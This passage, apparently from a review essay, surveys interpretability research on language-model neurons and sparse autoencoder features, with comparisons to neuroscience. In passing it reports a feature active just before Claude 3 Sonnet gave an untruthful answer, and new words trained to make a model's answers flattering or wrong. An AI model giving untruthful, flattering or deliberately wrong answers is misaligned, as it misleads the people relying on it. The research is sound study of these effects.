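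Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw five passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), with the neuron's activity given as whole numbers from 0 to 10. It then predicted activity on the same scale. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

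This is stricter than the way neuroscientists named the visual word form area, because the label has to predict activity in passages that were not used to write it. It also shows why one label fails for a polysemantic neuron. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose we test it on ten tokens, two that refer to Socrates, two to Los Angeles, three to other names and three to nothing in particular. The unit is fully active on the first four and silent on the rest.

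| Label | Active tokens it predicts | Tokens it wrongly predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Names | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Socrates or Los Angeles | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

A narrow label misses some of what the unit does, while a label broad enough to cover everything the unit does also predicts activity that doesn't occur. Price and Friston faced the same problem when they looked for one abstract label per region.

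Some scoring methods detect these errors better than others. In the OpenAI project, Leo Gao found a neuron for "don't stop" and noticed that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. A label such as "stop" can score well for a unit like this because it covers every case in which the unit is active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes two checks on whether a method's score falls when a correct label is made too narrow or too broad. Most methods failed at least one.

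Labels for rarely active units are hard to test on random text. If a unit is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random test set will probably contain none of those tokens, and even a wrong label gets a perfect score if the predictor always answers "inactive". Testers therefore have to deliberately include passages that activate the unit.

A label can also describe what activates a neuron without describing what the neuron does in the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports two tests of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The first checked whether each neuron responded to all and only the texts that referred to the concept in its label. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether it played a causal role in how the network handled that concept. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons they described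 had little or no causal effect.

The scores also depend on the model that makes the predictions. Feldhus and Kopf point out that this model is itself opaque, so a high score may reflect its ability to detect patterns more than the quality of the description.

### Several labels for one unit

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for image networks that starts with five candidate labels per neuron. An image generator produces ten pictures for each candidate, and the researchers run them through the network to see which candidate's pictures activate the neuron most. This resembles Machery's comparison of named rivals, except that the researchers can generate new evidence for the comparison. The method normally keeps only the best candidate, but an extension gives polysemantic neurons several labels.

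*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes writing several descriptions for each unit and measuring how much they differ. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. A unit counts as more polysemantic if its lists are farther apart on average.

This lets researchers measure the number of meanings, but the measurement relies on existing ideas of similarity. The neuron that responded to dogs' heads and a spoon would look polysemantic if its descriptions were "dogs' heads" and "spoons", and would look monosemantic only once someone thought of "fur texture".

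Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) went further in *NeuronScope* by splitting descriptions into parts and improving each one. They took the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model from three open language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o wrote broad descriptions of what activated each neuron, then broke these into separate conditions, such as "activates when the symbol # appears". A clustering program grouped similar conditions, and the researchers took one from each group as a starting label. GPT-4o then revised each label up to five times, writing eight versions each time and keeping the one that best predicted the neuron's activity.

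The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in Gemma and Qwen. Revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.33 to 0.39 in layer 10 of Llama and from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma. But even the highest average was only 0.66, a correlation that accounts for about 44% of the variation in activity.

The gains also don't show that several labels are better than one, because Liu and colleagues compared their method with a version that had the same number of labels and differed only in skipping the revision. If the final scores used the same passages that guided the revision, part of the gain may come from choosing whichever of up to 40 versions happened to score best on those passages. Liu and colleagues did compare their labels with those from a single-label method, but only by showing descriptions of a few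 neurons side by side.

One of those comparisons seems to favour the single label, which describes a neuron in Llama as responding to the names of certain American cities, often near the name of a university. The cities include Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Pullman and Stillwater, all college towns. NeuronScope's three labels are the word "Rolla" (another college town), towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. Someone with only those three labels would not know that the neuron favours places like Corvallis over places like Paris.

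For another Llama neuron, two of the six final labels concern the # sign that starts a comment in code. The first draft included words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six labels covers them. The method counts groups of descriptions, so its count can differ from the number of things a neuron responds to.

### What a good score leaves open

According to *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a high automated score "signifies that the feature represents a single, coherent concept". A feature here is a unit in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers hope these features will be easier to label than neurons.

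Zhang and Wang argue that a high score doesn't justify this conclusion. A unit that responds to five unrelated concepts can score as well as a unit that responds to one, provided the description lists all five. They present this as an argument, not an experimental result, but the table above shows that it is correct. "Socrates or Los Angeles" scores 1.00 for the unit that responds to both, and "Socrates" would score 1.00 for a unit that responded only to Socrates. The score measures how well a description predicts the unit's activity, not whether the unit has one function.

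Limiting the length of the description helps only a little. Zhang and Wang asked for at most 15 words, which is still enough to list unrelated things such as "Socrates, Los Angeles, commas, coffee and XML tags". A strict limit would also penalise a unit that has a single function but needs a long description.

Zhang and Wang's main finding concerns which features to test. Researchers usually average scores over randomly chosen features, although a few features account for much more of the activity than the rest. Zhang and Wang calculated each feature's share of the total activity on every token. If three features are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Zhang and Wang then averaged each feature's share over many tokens, ranked the features in each SAE by this average, which they call dominance, and took equal samples from each quarter of the ranking.

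A language model labeled each sampled feature based on 20 passages that strongly activated the feature. The model then received new passages in groups of three, one each of high, middle and low activity, and ranked them by activity using only the label. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the others. Accuracy was lower for the dominant features in 65% of the SAEs.

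The difference of 2.3 points is small and varies with the type of SAE. It was more than five points for two common types and slightly reversed for two others. The main tests used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. In later tests on three larger Qwen3 models, dominant features scored lower in only 42% to 50% of the SAEs, no better than chance. For Gemma-2-9B, they scored lower in 75%. The pattern is common in the smaller models, but it isn't clear that it holds in larger ones.

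Longer labels did not remove the difference. Zhang and Wang repeated the test on 28 SAEs with limits of 15, 30 and 60 words. Overall accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2%, but the dominant features remained between four and five points behind. This is some evidence against the idea that polysemantic units only need fuller descriptions. But the language model's labels often did not keep to the word limits, and their average length grew only from 23 words to 35.

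It is less certain that the dominant features have more meanings. Some of the lowest-scoring ones have labels that sound quite unified, such as XML tags and their attributes. A feature could respond only to XML and still score badly, because the label doesn't predict which pieces of XML activate it most. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their score doesn't count concepts. Their tests on artificial data with 128 known concepts give more direct evidence. In those tests, the dominant features matched combinations of the form "A or B" better than any single concept, with an average correlation of 0.62 for the combinations and 0.45 for the single concepts.

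Dominant features were also more redundant. Each feature adds a particular pattern to the network's activations when it is active, and Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their patterns were very similar. In a typical SAE, a dominant feature had 1.64 times as many of these near-duplicates as the average feature.

Redundant features can have quite different labels. In one small language model, one feature responds to "the" and another mostly to possessives such as "whose", and they are rarely active together. But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's pattern to the network's activations, both usually made "aim" a more likely next word. Labels based on the inputs would correctly describe when each feature is active, but would not show that the two have much the same effect on the next word.

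### The coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, using labels written by a language model. Some features worked well. One in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up while the model completed "My favorite drink is" changed the answer from a margarita to coffee.

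A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", which also occurs in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they turned the feature down. Another feature, with a label about Morocco, responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

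Ronge and colleagues say that such failures could come from the feature, the automated label or the steering. In the coffee case, the label seems to be at fault. The feature responds to "coff", and turning it down suppresses words that begin with "coff", so "the word piece 'coff'" accurately describes both its inputs and its effects. They still consider this a failure of feature extraction, because it was meant to find human concepts, not strings of letters. But for a researcher who only wants to know what a unit does, the case is a good example of keeping the unit and improving the label.

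Other failures are harder to repair this way. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently. Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each. Only the feature for cafés and coffee culture scored highest on its own words.

A feature in layer 15 with a label about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens, so its activity is almost no evidence that a text concerns the climate. For the same reason, activity in a brain region that is active in many tasks is weak evidence of any particular function. These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues don't claim that they are representative, but they show that a precise-sounding label can be useless for reverse inference.

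The coffee feature also shows that a list of labels can miss what its items have in common. A multi-description method might have labelled the feature "coffee" and "coffins", which would have scored well on most text but given no reason to expect a response to "coffers". The label "the word piece 'coff'" predicts that response, if the model splits "coffers" the same way, and explains why two unrelated things activate the same unit.

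Nobody has found anything comparable to "coff" for neuron 55, which responds to cats and cars. A list of the things it responds to may be the best available description, and it lets researchers predict many of the neuron's responses. But the list doesn't explain why cats and cars share a neuron, or how later layers can respond differently to cats and cars when neuron 55 may have the same activation for both.

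## Replacing neurons with learned features as the unit to be labelled

If neuron 55 responds to both cats and cars because of superposition, then "cat" and "car" are good categories, and a label for the neuron covers parts of several overlapping features. Researchers can then keep their categories, but they need to label features instead of neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If the first coordinate is neuron 1's activity and the second is neuron 2's, A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, their contributions add up. To read off a feature, a later neuron multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the two results.

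If only A is present, the readouts for A, B and C are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative numbers are interference. Since the later neurons pass on only positive values, they set both to 0 and recover all three features exactly.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts for A, B, C | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
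| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

As a result, both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 goes up for A and down for B and C, so a value of −0.5 could come from either B or C. Neuron 2 goes up for B and down for C. Rotating the triangle by 45 degrees would make neuron 1 positive for A and C, and neuron 2 positive for A and B, without changing any readout, because the readouts depend only on the angles between the directions.

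When two features are present, the later layer reads each at half strength, and when all three are present they cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, more than one is present in about 1% of the cases where any is. If each is present half the time, that share rises to 57%.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They square the product of the feature's direction with itself, then divide by the sum of its squared products with all the directions, including its own. For A this is

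1² / (1² + (−1/2)² + (−1/2)²) = 2/3

so the three features together use up exactly two dimensions. In their toy network, the best solution gives the most important features a dimension each, lets less important ones share, and ignores the least important. Features share only if the inputs are sparse enough. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be +a or −a, their formula requires it to be nonzero less than a third of the time. This could explain why InceptionV1 has tidy curve detectors as well as neurons like 55.

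Combining neurons may also explain how later layers can treat cats and cars differently when neuron 55 responds equally to both. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that needs input from both to reach its threshold will respond only to car wheels.

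### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even if the layer has room for every feature. For example, if two neurons store two features at right angles to each other, but the features' directions are turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features. Scherlis and colleagues treat this as a separate cause of polysemanticity because rotating the axes gives each feature its own axis. Rotation can't do that for the triangle, which has three features and only two axes.

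Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that a network's random starting weights can cause this even when it has enough neurons for all its features. A network might also represent some properties as something other than a direction. And a neuron that looks polysemantic may respond to a single property that people have no word for, in which case the problem does lie in the categories.

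A polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition. Researchers have built small networks that clearly use it, but it is less certain that superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in large networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

In the triangle we chose the directions ourselves. In a real network nobody knows them, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to guess them. It takes the network's activations on one token, a list of numbers x, and computes the strength of each feature:

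fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that feature i looks for, the dot is the same multiply-and-add operation as in the triangle, and bᵢ sets how strong the match has to be. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' output directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

The number of features m is usually many times the number of neurons. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the average of the following as small as possible:

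|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x)|d₁| + f₂(x)|d₂| + … + fₘ(x)|dₘ|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The activity penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because the SAE could otherwise avoid it by making its activations tiny and its output directions long.

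Because of the penalty, the SAE always understates a feature's strength, as the triangle shows. Suppose A is present and the SAE has found the right direction. If it activates the feature at strength s, the total is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2 rather than at the true strength of 1. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

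A more serious problem is that training rewards having few active features, whether or not they are the right ones. When A and B are both present in the triangle, an SAE can rebuild the activity with features A and B at full strength, at a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature with direction (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild it alone, at a penalty of λ. If A and B occur together often enough, training will favour this "A and B" feature, although we built the layer with only three features.

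### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using activations from the middle of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

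One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. It responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero and other errors, so Templeton and colleagues labelled it as representing errors in code. When they turned it up on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they turned it strongly down on the faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the error. The case for this label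 is persuasive because the researchers tried to disprove it with near misses, much as others had tested "fur texture" with a spoon.

Templeton and colleagues also compared the features with neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features weren't simply copies of individual neurons. They then had another model label 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use the labels to predict their activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features on average.

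"Scaling Monosemanticity" acknowledges that it had no way to check whether these features were the right ones, and that it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of them. It was also easier to show that the Golden Gate Bridge was present when the bridge feature was active than that the feature was active whenever the bridge was mentioned.

### Testing features against random baselines

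Later work has mostly been less encouraging. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model wrote a label for each of 100 features, then used the label to judge whether marked words in new passages would activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions were about the same, even though the random version had learned nothing.

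The labels for the random copies can be accurate. Every occurrence of "coffee" enters a random copy as the same list of numbers, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve such structure, so an SAE can find a feature for the word. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance. A good label can therefore describe a network's input text without describing anything the network learned.

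Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained networks spread their activity over more distinct tokens, whereas those in the random copies mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The code-error feature can't be a single-token feature, because its response to "rihgt" depends on the context. The random-network result is therefore a good reason to distrust average label scores, but a weaker reason to distrust individual features that someone has tested with near misses.

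Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find the right directions, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known ones. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the directions, some of which were much more common than others. Although the SAEs had 3,200 features, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, so the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is little evidence that its features are correct.

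Their artificial layer was probably more crowded than a real one. It had 20 active features for 100 dimensions, whereas their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 for 2,304 dimensions. When they made all 3,200 directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. But the number of features TopK keeps must be set in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when that number rose from 20 to 50.

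Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while fixing some parts at random values. These partly random SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing specific facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). This counts less against SAEs than the scores alone suggest, because the rest of each SAE could still learn. If the output directions are random, for example, training can still choose when each feature is active, which is all a label score measures. In another version, the directions could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. Still, anyone who cites such scores as evidence of having found the network's own features has to explain why partly random SAEs get similar ones.

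### What steering and probes add

Changing a feature and watching the output is better evidence than a label score because it tests whether the feature affects anything. But the effect may come from a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combined two parts. One tracked a concept but didn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction passed the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer, although the unedited network never worked this way. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum could have similar side effects.

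An SAE also doesn't reproduce the activations exactly. If a researcher changes a feature and then puts the SAE's reconstruction into the network, the output reflects both the change and the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activations, so that the error doesn't affect the comparison.

SAEs have also done poorly against simpler methods when researchers know in advance what they want to find. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained on labelled examples to detect one property. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and their team put fundamental SAE research on hold. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple baselines could match SAEs in finding spurious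 correlations and poor-quality data. In a test of how well each method could make a model answer in a chosen language, directions taken from the raw activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

These results count against SAEs more than against directions, because a probe is a direction across many neurons. But a probe can only find a category that somebody has already named. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE can find features nobody thought to look for, such as one for internal conflict that was active just before their model gave an untruthful answer.

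How sparse an SAE should be is also unsettled. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active features typically account for 7.8% of the activity on a token, even in SAEs with thousands of features. Sparser SAEs concentrated activity in fewer features in 17 of the 18 groups of SAEs they compared for GPT-2 Small. They ask whether sparsity splits activations into finer units or just suppresses the minor features, so that a few dominant ones account for more of the activity.

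### When mixing is useful in itself

Under superposition, mixed responses are a drawback of saving space, but neuroscientists have proposed that mixing can be useful in itself. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training monkeys on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled cells in the prefrontal cortex. If each cell could serve only one task, the prefrontal cortex would run out of cells after two or three tasks. Mixed selectivity removes this limit by letting one cell take part in several tasks.

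Miller and Fusi (2013) illustrate the benefit with a version of the exclusive-or problem. Suppose a monkey sees a star or a circle, then another star or circle, and has to respond if they match. Neuron 1 is active if the first picture is a circle, and neuron 2 if the second is. A readout cell adds up their activity, weighted by w₁ and w₂, and responds if the total is above a threshold.

No choice of weights makes this work. The totals are 0 for two stars and w₁ + w₂ for two circles, so the totals for the matching pairs add up to w₁ + w₂. The totals for the non-matching pairs are w₁ and w₂, which have the same sum. The matching pairs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the non-matching pairs are both below it. Adding more cells tuned to one picture or the other wouldn't help, because it would only change the weights.

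The solution is to add a neuron that codes the product of the other two, so that it is active only when both pictures are circles. The readout cell gives it a weight of 2 and the others a weight of −1:

| First picture | Second picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 (product) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Star | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | Circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Circle | Star | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
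| Circle | Circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any threshold between −1 and 0 now gives the right answer. The benefit depends on the mixing being non-linear, meaning that the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts. A third neuron that responded to the sum of the first two would not help. Each neuron's activity in the triangle is such a sum, so superposition lets the layer store more features but doesn't by itself let a readout make new distinctions.

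This complicates the plan to replace neurons with features. A researcher who broke the monkey's activity down into "first picture" and "second picture" would miss the product that makes the task possible. An SAE might find a feature for "two circles", but as the triangle showed, it might also create a feature for a pair just because the pair is common. To show that the brain or network uses the combination, researchers also have to check whether later stages respond to it differently from its parts.

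Fusi, Miller, Rigotti and others had earlier analysed 237 prefrontal cells from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The task had 24 combinations of first picture, second picture and type of memory test. The researchers added noise to each cell's responses so that its average no longer differed between the two types of test, but a program could still identify the type of test from the activity of the whole population. Extrapolating to larger populations, they estimated that a simple readout could draw any yes-or-no distinction among the 24 combinations, about 17 million in all. Simulated cells that each coded one variable allowed fewer than 256 distinctions. The recorded activity supported fewer distinctions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that cells' responses to combinations of variables matter for behaviour.

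*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, by contrast, reports only limited non-linear mixing in both areas. But *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, says that recordings have found only marginal linear mixing. How often recordings find the useful, non-linear kind seems to depend on the task and perhaps on the analysis.

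Mixed cells don't need any special arrangement either. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a model network with random, fixed internal connections in which 99.9% of the 1,000 units showed mixed selectivity. This resembles Heap and colleagues' result for random language models, but the randomness is less of a problem here because random mixtures can still give a trained readout the combinations it needs.

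### Ranges and regions of activity

Some researchers still label neurons, but give different labels to different ranges of a neuron's activity. Haider and colleagues sorted texts by concept, such as sports or business news, and found that a neuron's activity for each concept had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For the neurons most involved, these distributions overlapped only a little. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each concept to the range of a neuron's activity within τ standard deviations of the concept's average, where the researcher chooses τ. Suppressing a neuron only within that range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than suppressing it entirely.

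In the triangle, ranges would only sometimes identify the active feature. A value of 1 in neuron 1 indicates A, but −0.5 could mean B or C, and 0.5 could mean A at half strength or A and B together. Haider and colleagues relied on concepts that came with their datasets, and in early layers the distributions overlapped substantially. Their method makes it easier to edit a known concept in a network, but it is less helpful for finding out which concepts the network has.

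Black and colleagues propose using regions of activation space, called polytopes, as the unit. Within a polytope, each later neuron stays either on or off, so the network behaves like a linear calculation. They object to using directions because a direction's meaning can depend on the strength of the activation along it. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

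For the triangle, the three readouts divide the plane into six such regions. Three correspond to A, B or C alone, and the other three to pairs of features at equal strength. The region therefore shows which features are present even when the readouts get their strengths wrong. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so researchers would have to group the regions before labelling them. Black and colleagues suggest that nearby regions will usually have similar meanings, which would make grouping possible.

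### From brain regions to brain networks

Neuroscientists have also looked for a better unit by moving from single regions to networks of regions. Uddin (2023) uses "large-scale brain network" for sets of regions whose signals fluctuate together, which other researchers have called resting-state networks, intrinsic connectivity networks or functional brain networks. She asks researchers to state the scale at which they define a network, because scanners mostly can't resolve anything smaller than a cubic millimetre. A network in this sense is therefore very different from a circuit of connected cells.

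Anderson doubts that networks are any more selective than regions. When he and his colleagues built functional profiles for networks, they described what they measured as "dispositional tendencies", the same kind of description they gave regions, rather than as a function that each network performs. As we saw earlier, a network supposedly dedicated to understanding other people was also active when people recalled information.

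There is also a mathematical reason not to expect much from pooling. Averaging profiles always gives a diversity score at least as high as the mean of their individual scores. Suppose one region's profile is 70% language and another's is 70% vision, with 10% for each of the other three domains. Both score 0.68. Their average is 40% language, 40% vision and 10% for each of the other two domains, which scores 0.86.

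Activity in several regions together can identify a task's domain better than activity in one region. Suppose region 1 is active in 60% of language and action tasks and 10% of vision and reasoning tasks, and region 2 is active in 60% of language and vision tasks and 10% of the others. If all four domains are equally likely, knowing only that region 1 is active raises the probability of language from 25% to 43%. If the two regions respond independently within each domain, knowing that both are active raises it to 73%. Similarly, Black and colleagues' two polysemantic neurons together identify a car wheel.

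So the brain may have selective networks, but neuroscientists may usually study the wrong kind. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B represents 2,304 activations with 73,728 features, whereas sorting dozens of brain regions into a few networks leaves fewer units, each of which has to cover more tasks. A closer counterpart to superposition would be many overlapping networks, with each region belonging to several. Yeo and colleagues' cognitive components come nearer to this. But a study that averages over many people and laboratories may miss combinations specific to one person or moment, whereas an SAE can learn from hundreds of millions of tokens processed by one unchanging network.

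## New words for distinctions that networks make and people do not

Researchers still label SAE features with ordinary words. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was easy to name because programmers already had the concept of a code error. But a network may also have model-native categories, which are distinctions it represents and uses whether or not people have a word for them. If some of these match no existing word, researchers could find the right unit and still have no accurate name for it.

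*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo surprised top Go players with its 37th move in a game it won against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move came from a general pattern that people had not thought of and still don't understand.

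A familiar word can also mislead when it nearly fits. OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would add a subscript M, for machine, to the word "sentiment", as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A similar mark on "visual word form area" might have prevented some confusion about that brain region.

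They also think that successful words are neither too exact nor too general. Nobody needs a word for one particular arrangement of chairs around a table, and "thing" gives a listener almost no information. "Sensorimotor integration" was too general a label for the word-form patch.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that a long description in existing words can stand in for any new word, but they say that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without "house", for example, English would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their argument is therefore weaker than the claim in their title. It supports new words as a convenience, but doesn't show that networks contain anything existing words can't describe.

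They also argue that the gap won't close as models improve, and that systems that outperform people will widen it because people don't yet know how to do what such systems do. This doesn't follow in general, since a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division and engineers understand every step it takes.

### Training a new word into a model

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add a token with its own embedding and put it into ordinary instructions. They pair each instruction with two responses, one that shows the word's intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new embedding to make the first response more likely than the second. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

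In their first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On new instructions, Gemma, a small open model from Google, never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", but many of its responses met them when the request used the new word.

The second word was intended to mean variety. A stronger model wrote several responses to each instruction, each one after seeing the earlier ones, and training favoured the latest response over the one before it. Hewitt and colleagues then had Gemma find a secret number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Gemma usually guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance, close to the 2 in 9 expected from guessing only those two numbers. With the new word, its guesses were much more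 varied and it was much more likely to succeed.

These experiments show that a new word can convey a human idea to a model better than the existing word does. They aren't evidence of model-native categories, since people already have the ideas of length and variety. A third experiment tried to learn an idea from the model instead. Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and a new word was trained to stand for whatever separated the high scores from the low ones. With the new word in place of "good", requests for an "extremely good" response produced an average score of 3.8, while requests for an "extremely not good" one produced 3.2 and sometimes a refusal. So Gemma tends to give refusals low marks, which is useful to know but easy to describe in ordinary English.

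In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), the same group trained new words for seven properties of an answer. To compare these words with English descriptions, they asked the model what each word meant and used its reply in place of the word. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

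| Intended property of answers | New word | Model's own description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which is some evidence that English was sufficient here. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had produced the training examples by asking for these properties in English. The exception was frequent use of the word "like". The model's description of that property worked badly, although the property is easy to state in English: "use the word 'like' a lot". A model's failure to describe a distinction is therefore poor evidence that people have no words for it.

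Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word for one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues then asked it for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from 42.9 sentences on average to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. The two models do use the word differently from people, though a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that a short one would do.

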